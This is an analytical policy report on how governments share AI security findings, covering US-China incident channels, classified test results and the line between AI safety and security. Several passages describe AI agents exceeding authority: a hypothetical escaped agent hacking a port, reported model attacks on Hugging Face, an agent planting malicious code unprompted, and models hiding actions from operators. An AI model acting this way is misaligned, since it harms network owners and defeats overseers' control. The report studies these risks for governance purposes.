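The rule can also prevent a government from explaining its decisions at home. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal made the British government publish seven paragraphs summarising what American officials had told British intelligence about the mistreatment of Binyam Mohamed, a detainee. American officials had warned that publication could harm intelligence sharing. Three years later, Parliament restricted the courts' power to order such disclosures. A minister who banned an AI model because of American intelligence might be unable to show Parliament or a court why.

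### What companies need to protect

A testing institute that examines an unreleased model learns information valuable to competitors, such as how the model's safeguards work and when the company plans to sell it. These are usually commercial secrets, which contracts and trade secret law protect, and a security clearance doesn't give anyone the right to see them. The company therefore has something like originator control over them. To send a developer's technical documents to its Australian counterpart, the British institute would need permission from both the developer and the British government.

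Institutes that rely on voluntary access have a strong reason to respect a company's wish for confidentiality. But a company may also want to hide a result because it is embarrassing. A contract can protect the company's technical details while leaving the government free to say that a model is dangerous.

### The Chatham House Rule

Many private meetings on AI use the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who else was present. The British government similarly published notes on the Bletchley roundtables without attributing any views.

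The Chatham House Rule lets participants in a meeting use what they hear, as long as they don't reveal who said it. This makes it easier for an official to give a frank opinion about an ally's policy, but it doesn't keep dangerous information secret. If an official mentions a way round a model's safeguards, any participant may publish it the next day, whereas someone who leaked the same detail from a classified briefing could go to prison. Because the rule has no legal force and requires no clearance, Chinese and American researchers who could never attend the same classified meeting can hold discussions under it.

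### A hypothetical test result

In a hypothetical case, Britain's AI Security Institute tests an unreleased model from an American company. In a controlled exercise, volunteers without biology training plan part of a biological attack much better with the model than with internet search alone.

The institute first tells British security officials and the developer, which can delay the release or strengthen the safeguards. The officials then divide the result into parts and classify each one separately, because a single classification level for the whole file would make even a general warning secret.

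| Who receives it | What they could receive | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The conclusion, and what the developer has done about it | British ministers and the institute, after consulting the developer |
| International Network | The general design of the test, and mistakes to avoid | The institute, on advice from security officials |
| A close ally's cleared staff | Test questions, detailed scores, and how testers got past the safeguards | British security officials, and the developer for its own secrets |
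| Nobody abroad | Intelligence about people who might seek such help | The agency that collected it |

The developer may already have some of the most sensitive material. If the institute ran the test on the developer's servers, records of the questions and answers could be in California. Information the developer never had, such as a report about a group that wants a weapon, is the most likely to stay in Britain. If that report came from French intelligence, Britain would need French consent to show it even to the United States.

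The close ally would probably be the United States, whose agencies run similar tests through TRAINS. American staff with security clearances could repeat the British test and catch an error, but they could not send its questions to Japan without British consent. If they found the same problem in another company's model, the finding would belong to the United States, and Britain would need American permission to share it.

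The International Network has no published arrangement for classified documents, so British officials would have to assume that anything they sent might spread. They could still tell members that tests based on written exam questions had missed the problem. Kenya's or Singapore's testers could use that advice to improve their own work without seeing a dangerous answer. Sharing the advice but withholding the answers would roughly match the "selective disclosure" that Canada's institute recommended.

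For ministers, timing is the hardest part of a public announcement. If the model is unreleased, they can wait for the developer. If it is already on sale, an early announcement would show attackers which model to try, but a late one would leave other countries unprepared. No international rule sets the timing. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. Governments have no such duty after an alarming test result, so Brazil's health ministry would hear of one only if someone in London chose to share it.

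### Does secrecy help states cooperate?

The American political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) that states can share secret information. They start from what they call a disclosure dilemma. A government with evidence that another state is breaking international rules would like to expose it, but the evidence may reveal which spy or satellite obtained it. The rule-breaker can then arrest the spy or move the equipment. Similarly, a company with proof of unfair trade may hesitate to disclose it if it contains the company's own prices and costs.

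Carnegie and Carson's solution is an international organisation that can keep secrets. A government privately shows evidence to the organisation, whose experts analyse it. The organisation then acts on the evidence without releasing it widely. This differs from the common view that international organisations help mainly by making information public.

They test the argument on nuclear proliferation, war crimes, trade and foreign investment, using statistics, archives and interviews. For the nuclear case, also published as *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), they collected new data on the intelligence that states gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and analysed the full set of proliferation cases. They found that after the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

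In 1993, for example, Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, showed the agency's governing board American satellite images of a North Korean nuclear site in a closed session. The images persuaded the board, and within days it called for an inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had a rule much like originator control. Prosecutors could accept confidential information as a lead but could not disclose it without the provider's consent, so they had to find other evidence to use in open court.

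The statistical results are harder to interpret than the mechanism. The IAEA began to use intelligence more after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, as the Cold War was ending. The discovery and the end of the Cold War both gave governments other reasons to share more.

Carnegie and Carson also identify ways that sharing secret intelligence can weaken accountability. States that supply intelligence gain subtle influence, because they can choose which violations the organisation hears about. Confidentiality also reduces transparency, because the public and most governments cannot examine the evidence behind a decision. An independent body can reduce the danger of false evidence, but only if its experts see the originals. In 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq seeking uranium from Niger, and the agency's staff soon established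 that they were forgeries, which they could not have done from a summary.

The argument only partly fits AI. A state that reports a secret reactor is accusing another state of breaking a treaty, but a dangerous AI test result usually breaks no international rule. The state that finds a new capability may also want to use it. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, whose inspectors can check one government's classified evidence on behalf of others. Governments share such evidence about AI mostly in pairs or within alliances, where the recipient has to rely on its own experts and whatever the sender chooses to show.

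### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In 2026, AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and state secrets private. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models, and had promptly reported them to the US government. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates.

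Confidential reporting worked in one important respect, because competing companies told the government about discoveries they could not safely publish. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the private conversations began in the summer, that they involved the NSA, CAISI and at least three companies, including Google, and that the secret held for months.

The government's response is less clear. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. VandeHei also reports a request but could not establish whether every company complied. The joint statement mentions neither a request nor a pause, and the NSA has since disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing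 AI* (Barrett, 2026). The NSA probably did make some form of request, since several journalists with different sources reported it, but the exact terms are unknown.

American agencies made part of the matter public on 2 December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes them as saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

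Because the disclosure was only partial, people online filled the gaps with increasingly dire speculation, including fears for the banking system, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. Some of the confusion arose because Anthropic had published unrelated research on cryptography two days before the warning. Still, the agencies could tell everyone what to do without explaining why. A bank in Nairobi can switch to newer encryption without knowing what the companies found, so secrecy is less harmful here than it would be if the repair depended on the details.

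#### What did allied governments know?

*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse called it new and "valid", which suggests that British specialists had received more than the public warning. Asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, he said those questions were "for NSA". His answer is consistent with originator control, though he did not use the term.

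Martin gives no date for the American briefing and mentions no other government that received one, so it is unclear whether the other three Five Eyes members, or Germany and France, heard anything before the public did. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports that European cybersecurity officials and researchers fear having to rely on US intelligence agencies as the final judge of whether their infrastructure is secure, but this does not prove that the US left their governments uninformed.

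In either case, an ally that sees only a summary depends on the NSA. Because the NSA also breaks foreign codes, the ally cannot rule out that the agency delayed a warning to exploit a weakness, although its public advice to adopt stronger encryption is some evidence against this. Even the two governments known to share the secret gave somewhat different advice. The NSA called for immediate acceleration on its most sensitive networks, while Britain kept its existing timetable, which set a 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. Other countries had to choose between the two recommendations without seeing the evidence.

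#### Should governments restrict the research itself?

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that testing cryptography makes it stronger, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her when they wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both companies have a commercial interest in continuing the research, but their argument is consistent with cryptographers' long-standing practice of trusting a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it.

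VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. A pause would leave less to steal. It would also give network operators more time to upgrade, unless someone elsewhere made the same discovery in the meantime. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. Geo News reports that Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expected restrictions to fail because foreign companies would do the research instead.

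According to Reuters' sources, the NSA was considering measures that went well beyond a pause. These included American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and a right to see significant findings first. One source said that some non-American cryptographers might be unable to read their own work once officials had classified it. The US government would then control a secret that a foreigner had discovered. This could be awkward even with Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, because a British researcher might need US permission to tell the British government about a weakness in its own networks. Reuters could not establish how widely the NSA planned to apply the rules, or whether they would be compulsory.

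## How are China and other outside states dealt with, and how have they responded?

American agencies used classified channels to tell their British partners about the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026. The United States holds occasional talks with China about a few dangers that could hurt both countries. China has objected to the groups that exclude it and has founded its own international organisation. Many other governments belong to no inner circle on AI security, and at the UN they have asked first for help building their own capacity.

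### Official talks between the United States and China

The two governments have discussed AI officially since May 2024, mostly without publishing more than a few sentences each time.

| Date and place | Main participants | Agenda on AI | What they made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | White House and State Department officials; Chinese diplomats and technology officials | Risks of advanced AI | Separate summaries |
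| November 2024, Lima | Presidents Biden and Xi | AI and nuclear weapons | Understanding that humans decide on nuclear use |
| May 2026, Beijing | Presidents Trump and Xi | Whether to open regular talks | Plan for talks between the governments |
| 20 September 2026, New York | US Treasury secretary and trade representative; a Chinese vice-premier | Warnings about AI incidents | One sentence from China; remarks by the Treasury secretary |
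| 24–25 September 2026, Washington | Trump and Xi | Risks, benefits and incidents | A dialogue and a communication channel |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Military use; AI safety | The Treasury secretary's account of an understanding |

Biden and Xi had agreed to the Geneva meeting six months earlier. American officials said beforehand that their controls on technology exports were not up for negotiation. Afterwards they said they had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese side said it had protested against American restrictions. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

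Meeting during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed for the first time that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. China had reportedly resisted any talks on nuclear arms for months. The understanding is not a treaty, and neither side can inspect the other's command systems to check compliance. It also required little change from the United States, which had already adopted a similar rule for its own forces.

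Before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Trump and Xi still agreed to start talks on AI between their governments. Commentators in both countries expected rivalry to continue. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the summit with a more pragmatic approach to AI but says competition in advanced technology is intensifying. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, predicts that future contacts will limit risks without resolving the main conflicts.

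Another idea for the 2026 talks was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups and criminal gangs. Both governments would benefit, since neither wants these groups to have a model that can find unknown software flaws or help design a pathogen. But several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and a government cannot control who downloads them. The American and Chinese summaries of the September agreement do not mention the idea.

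#### The incident channel

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, in New York on 20 September 2026. The talks were mainly about trade, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) devotes only one sentence to AI. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The earlier Geneva meeting took place outside those consultations. Bessent said he had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents related to national security, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

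Trump and Xi approved a version of this in Washington a few days later. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The White House also said both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence". But *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, announces the same two measures and calls it artificial intelligence throughout. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

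Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents are serious enough for the channel, which some people have compared to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Bessent had proposed warnings about national security, whereas the White House and Xinhua wrote about incidents in general. If a popular chatbot gave thousands of people dangerous medical advice, that would be an AI incident but not a national security one, and officials in Washington and Beijing might disagree about whether to report it. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said by mid-November who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

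#### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, relies on his account alone.

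If Bessent is right, the understanding covers far more than the one from Lima, which was limited to nuclear weapons. It may also require less, since an officer who approves an AI system's target list after glancing at it for a few seconds is "involved" but has hardly made the decision. Bessent also did not explain what counts as a major operation.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety but gives no details of the guardrails, and Bessent did not mention them in the interview. The governments had promised another round of their new dialogue by November. The Korea Times took that round to be the Shenzhen summit, and it is unclear whether officials held a separate one.

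The understandings that the United States and China reached in Lima and Shenzhen concern military AI, which the AI summits and the UN's Global Dialogue do not cover. On civilian frontier models, the two countries have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but have not publicly accepted any limit on what their companies build.

### Why do rivals discuss narrow dangers and refuse wider cooperation?

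A government can gain from discussing accidents even with a country it is otherwise trying to defeat. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into the network of a Chinese port. Chinese defenders might reasonably take this for an American attack and retaliate. A call from Washington could prevent that without setting the United States back in the technology race. The scenario is plausible, since Roytburg notes that OpenAI's models hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026.

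Such a warning can also be short. The Chinese defenders need to know that nobody ordered the attack, which systems the agent has reached, and how to stop it. They don't need the model's weights or a description of its training. This fits what Bucknall and colleagues found, that rivals can share procedures more safely than they can share test methods or computers.

Even a short warning has drawbacks for the sender, however. The American government would be admitting that one of its leading companies had lost control of a model and revealing roughly what the model can do. If the agent had got in through an undisclosed software flaw that American intelligence agencies also used, those agencies might want to say nothing. The channel allows a quick warning but does not remove these reasons for delay.

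Wider cooperation would require both governments to give up more. Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and the United States kept competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent argued that American companies had to stay ahead because people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks.

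The Trump administration also wants to keep narrow talks from expanding. After the September summit, Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. A two-country channel suits this aim because it has no secretariat or voting members that could expand its mandate.

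Xi called in Washington for AI that is "always under human control", and in Shenzhen he urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Both leaders' positions match their countries' interests. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests in September, and China could more easily ask for chips as a partner in safety than as a rival. Trump has less to gain from rules that would apply to both countries, because the United States leads in computing power.

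The Treasury helps run the classified cyber tests under Executive Order 14409, so Bessent's department should know something about the capabilities he discusses with China. But the talks also cover tariffs and coal imports. If a trade dispute stopped them, it might also interrupt the work on AI incidents, unless the two governments had given that channel its own staff.

### China's objection to exclusive groups

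Chinese officials and state media say the United States uses security as a pretext for holding other countries back. Xi's criticism of an overstretched concept of national security is one version of this claim, and the state press made a similar complaint about the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. Science and Technology Daily predicted that the signatories could not stop the trend towards cooperation.

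*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) makes the case at greater length. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the work for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Ó hÉigeartaigh is the researcher who argued after the Paris summit that safety and security needed their own channels. The paper was also posted on a preprint server in November 2026. Its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and several European academics, but the writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference itself. The paper is therefore better evidence of how Chinese specialists see the problem than of an international consensus.

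Its argument starts from the fact that AI crosses borders, so no country can avoid its effects or control them alone. Recorded AI incidents grew from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Some countries have tried to gain an advantage through export controls and "technological blockades", but the authors say these measures have failed to stop AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. The authors also blame "zero-sum" thinking for making governments less willing and less able to respond together.

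The authors want a framework centred on the United Nations, and they look for models in other fields:

- the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines inspections with technical help
- the UN's climate panel, which assesses the science for governments
- the World Trade Organization, which settles disputes under common rules
- the World Health Organization, whose members must report outbreaks.

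The incident figures are weaker evidence than they look, because people used AI far more in 2024 than in 2019 and journalists wrote more about it. The claim about export controls is partly right. Chinese companies have continued to release capable models, including the one that British and American testers hurried to examine in July 2026. But Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel found the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". The controls may have limited China's computing power without preventing its companies from developing frontier models, although other causes could also explain the gap in computing power.

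A UN framework would not remove rivals' reasons for distrusting each other either. The nuclear comparison depends on governments accepting inspections, but Kratsios has ruled out "a globalist scheme of control".

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh find some small groups acceptable. They list the International Network of testing institutes, which China does not belong to, among the constructive efforts of recent years, and credit the United States with promoting it. They criticize countries for withholding technology, which differs from testers withholding dangerous details. A government could accept much of this criticism and still keep its tests for biological weapons secret.

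### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also built an institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, and Xi promoted it at that year's APEC summit. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement at the next conference, in July 2026. Asia Times (2026) counts partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the developing world, a count that probably excludes China. No major Western democracy signed, according to Roytburg.

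Chinese officials describe the organisation, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai, as a way for countries to cooperate more closely on innovation. They present it to developing countries as an alternative to dependence on a few American companies. At the 2026 conference, China's economic planning agency also published examples of successful AI use from more than 20 countries and an action plan with eight areas of cooperation, including computing power, open models and software, and security governance. Tanner and colleagues mention no arrangement for sharing secret test results or warnings about threats. A member might get a cheap model and help with running it without learning any more about the dangers Chinese security agencies have found in it.

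The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, made a related offer the same month at AI for Good, a UN summit in Geneva. It invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and testing capacity. The offer could appeal to governments outside the ten-member International Network. Countries that accepted both Chinese and American help might also notice when the two sides' tests gave different results for the same model.

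American officials could reply that China complains about exclusive groups while founding one. The comparison is only partly fair, because a group that offers its members technology does less harm to outsiders than one that restricts exports to them. Still, China argues that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance, so it is not obvious why it needs a separate organisation in Shanghai. One possible answer is that the UN works slowly and the United States can obstruct it, which is much like the reason Western governments give for meeting in small groups.

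Kazakhstan and Singapore can belong to both this organisation and Pax Silica, perhaps because both groups mainly offer economic cooperation. A country would probably find it harder to join intelligence-sharing arrangements on both sides, since each side would worry about what the other could learn.

### What other states sought at the UN

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance gave states outside these groups a place to set out their own priorities. It met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it. The agenda had four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, the divide between countries with and without it, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight.

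The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions over the previous six months. Governments were the only type of participant to rank capacity-building first. Capacity-building means helping countries get the computers, skills and institutions they need to use and regulate AI. Most other groups, such as researchers and civil society, put safety first.

This does not show that governments were indifferent to danger. A health ministry could do little with a technical report on a model's ability to help design a virus unless it had people who could read the report and decide what hospitals should do. Benefiting from security information therefore depends partly on capacity. The scientific panel similarly said that the AI divide also concerns the ability to influence how the technology develops. By its figures, all countries other than the United States and China together have about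 10% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about economic growth and AI adoption. Roberto Viola of the European Commission called for credible, independent science and warned against a race to the bottom. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for guaranteed access for developing countries.

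Tanner and colleagues report that several participants at a meeting later that month, held under the Chatham House Rule, described Geneva as the first real opportunity for developing countries to shape global AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The Dialogue's influence is uncertain because the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the scientific panel has a three-year mandate. The panel's co-chairs decided not to recommend policies, so that governments would not see its evidence as political.

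Small states have other ways to reach the companies. The leaders of Rwanda, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, among others, belong to a new UN-backed commission with executives from Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. The commission's first priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. A president who meets an AI executive twice a year can ask about a dangerous model, but the executive has no duty to answer, and the US government may have classified the relevant findings.

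Outside states have responded in different ways. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan, a founding member of the Chinese-led organisation, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". In the November committee vote on Russia's AI resolution, 47 countries took neither side.

### Using the same models without the same information

Banks in Ghana and Britain can rent the same American model on the same day, and criminals can use it against either of them. Britain's AI Security Institute may have spent weeks testing the model before release, and its officials can privately tell British banks which defences to check first. Ghana's central bank must usually wait for a public announcement, which may be brief or late.

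Delays in sharing test results matter more as models improve faster. The UN panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. A government that learns of a test result six months late may be preparing for models that attackers no longer use.

The same government also has trouble judging the advice it gets. If the United States warns it that a Chinese model is a security risk, it cannot easily tell whether American testers found a serious flaw or American officials want to protect a market. Chinese advice about American models raises the same question. A country with its own testing institute can check at least the models whose weights are public, but few countries have one.

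Lack of access to American models can also push organisations towards Chinese ones. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his staff had asked closed American models to help defend the company against OpenAI's models, but safeguards blocked the requests. This was presumably because defending a network involves many of the same questions as attacking one. The staff then used an open Chinese model, which Hugging Face's engineers could run themselves. A small country's cyber agency might have to rely on a foreign supplier, and it would be trusting a model that neither it nor its allies had tested. Delangue had a commercial reason to praise open models, since his company distributes them.

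The channel between Washington and Beijing also leaves out other countries. If an uncontrolled agent spread from an American laboratory to computers in China, Brazil and Indonesia, only China could expect a warning. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a broader system to the Security Council. It would start with limits every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then add ways to verify compliance, and finally a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI also called for rapid, shared reporting of incidents. Roytburg observes that only a few well-funded companies could easily afford the testing and verification they proposed, so both men were recommending rules that would suit their own businesses.

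#### The defenders' reply

Governments in the small groups can answer that outsiders already get what they most need, including public warnings from the Five Eyes agencies and patches for widely used software. Britain and the United States also publish assessments of open-weight Chinese models, the models that poorer countries are most likely to run on their own computers.

They can also point out that every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If 193 governments received the prompts that had defeated a model's safeguards, some would lose control of the list, and at least one might use it. Excluded states would be harmed too, and many of them have weaker defences than the countries that did the testing. Members of the small groups also pay for the tests and could reasonably expect to see the results first.

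This reply is convincing for prompts, exploit code and intelligence about particular attackers, but less convincing for conclusions. Ghana's central bank, for example, could prepare if it heard a week before release that a model was unusually good at attacking payment systems. Patches and public advice also do little for locally written software that no foreign tester has examined.

The bank might still benefit from tests it never sees if British testers' findings led the developer to strengthen the safeguards before release. But the Ghanaian authorities could not know whether that had happened, and would have no say in which dangers the testers examined.

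## Can safety and security be kept apart, and how could forums be designed?

A government that shares safety findings widely and security findings only with its partners must be able to tell the two apart. This is easy for a biased hiring system or stolen model weights. It is harder for a model that evades its operators, because an accident in a laboratory can become an attack on someone's network. Researchers disagree about how well the distinction holds in such cases, and proposals for reorganising international forums separate safety from security in different ways.

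### The case for separating them

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent. It defines safety as an AI system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

Their main illustration is a message sent over a network. Noise on the line can corrupt the message by accident, so the sender attaches a checksum, a number calculated from the text. If the recipient repeats the calculation and gets a different number, the message has changed. This doesn't stop an attacker, who can alter the message and attach a new checksum to match. For that, the sender needs a code calculated with a secret key that only the sender and recipient know.

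The example supports the view that human adversaries call for different expertise and some secrecy, but it also shows that little may need to be secret. Cryptographers publish their methods so that others can look for mistakes, and users hide only the key. Canada's testing institute proposed selective disclosure, which would apply a similar principle to AI tests.

An AI system can also be safe without being secure, or the reverse. Lin and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car that handles normal traffic well but is vulnerable to hackers, and a medical system that protects patients' data but gives biased results. They want safety rules to focus on testing before release, and security rules to set standards for cybersecurity and incident response.

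Their idea of security, however, covers only attacks on AI systems. It leaves out a central concern of security agencies, that someone might ask a chatbot for help with a pathogen. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that misuse is hard to classify.

### How one kind of failure leads to the other

A security failure can become a safety failure, as when a hacker takes control of a car and makes it crash. Safety flaws can also weaken security. If a model treats everything in its input as trustworthy, attackers can exploit that flaw through prompt injection. Fixing one weakness may also create another.

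Measures that improve safety sometimes weaken security, and the reverse is also true. Openness about how a model works helps researchers find its faults, but it may also help attackers find them. Training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate or less fair for ordinary users. Lin and colleagues define safety and security separately but conclude that developers should consider them together throughout a system's life.

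*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes the stronger claim that putting security threats ahead of safety hazards "will only escalate national-security failures". It focuses mainly on armed forces that adopt general-purpose models. These models give attackers more ways in, which could lead to imprecise targeting or a loss of human control. Loose use of safety terms can also lead officials responsible for managing risk to approve a system that only looks safe.

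This argument is about engineering practice and does not measure how often such failures occur. Diplomats do not approve weapons, but the argument still applies to small groups of states. If their officials discuss only hostile attackers, they may miss the ordinary design faults that let attackers in.

### Loss of control as the hard case

Lin and colleagues' test of intent only partly settles whether loss of control is a safety or a security problem. Nobody intends the harm, but an agent that hides its actions and looks for ways around restrictions behaves much like a human intruder, and containing it requires the skills of network defenders.

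Emergency planners have treated loss of control as a national security matter since at least 2024, when Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) included it among three scenarios the US government should prepare for. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe it as a threat to both national security and society. They note that loss of control appears in a California law, a bill before the US Senate and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI.

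Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have also studied how governments might respond to AI crises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the US government's most senior national security committee and had to recommend a response to an AI crisis. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) draws on both safety and security, recommending strong safety cultures and systems that are secure by design.

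In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running a routine test of how well models could carry out cyberattacks when an AI agent, without being instructed to, tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting harm but concluded that danger can come from agents that exceed their authority as well as from people who misuse them. This security test therefore produced important evidence about safety.

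The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* rates the severity of warning signs on a scale. At level 2, the behaviour appears in isolated incidents, or several research findings point to the same problem. At level 3, similar incidents occur across different uses. Level 4 signs include measurable harm and evidence that a system is strategically concealing what it does. At level 5, controls have broken down, corrective measures do not work, and the harm affects national security.

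It would make more sense for security agencies to prepare early for loss of control, and for governments to restrict particular details only when they become dangerous, than to wait or to classify everything at once. If governments kept loss of control out of security forums until level 5, their agencies would get involved when few ways to contain it remained. Classifying everything at level 2 would keep the evidence from many of the researchers who could find a remedy.

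### Do the same tests serve both fields?

The same test of a model's capabilities is often useful for both safety and security. If a model can break into a company's network, a criminal could use it to do so, and an uncontrolled agent could do it too. Some safeguards also help with both. Strict controls on copying a model's weights make it harder for someone to steal them and for the model to copy itself to another computer.

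Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, propose that the G7 address theft of model weights, weapons misuse and loss of control together. They point out that the G7 includes leading AI developers and already cooperates on security. Its members could do joint research on dangerous capabilities, share intelligence about AI-enabled attacks and coordinate what companies disclose. In October 2026, the G7's digital ministers moved slightly in this direction by discussing loss of control among other risks from frontier models. However, the G7 does not include China, whose companies could also lose control of a model.

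The expertise differs more when testers ask whether a person or a model will use a dangerous capability. A government needs informants or intercepted messages to find out whether a criminal gang plans to attack a hospital. Finding out whether a model would attack one without instructions requires researchers who study how the model behaves in many situations, and intelligence agencies have no obvious advantage in that research.

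As with weapons tests, the details need more secrecy than the conclusion. Other developers need to know that a model has hidden its actions from its operators, but not exactly how. Governments justify a separate security forum partly by the danger of helping attackers and the special knowledge of security agencies. These two reasons therefore apply to some of the evidence about loss of control, but not to the whole subject.

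### A summit with two tracks

Chatham House predicted in February 2026 that the Delhi summit would be too crowded to produce a meaningful agreement on governance. It recommended working out solutions in smaller settings first, then extending them at large gatherings.

In a January 2025 memo, the Oxford Martin School proposed a way to combine large and small meetings. Lucia Velasco was the lead author. Her 29 co-authors included Henry de Zoete, who led Britain's preparations for Bletchley as the prime minister's AI adviser, and researchers from several Chinese institutions. They did not all endorse every recommendation.

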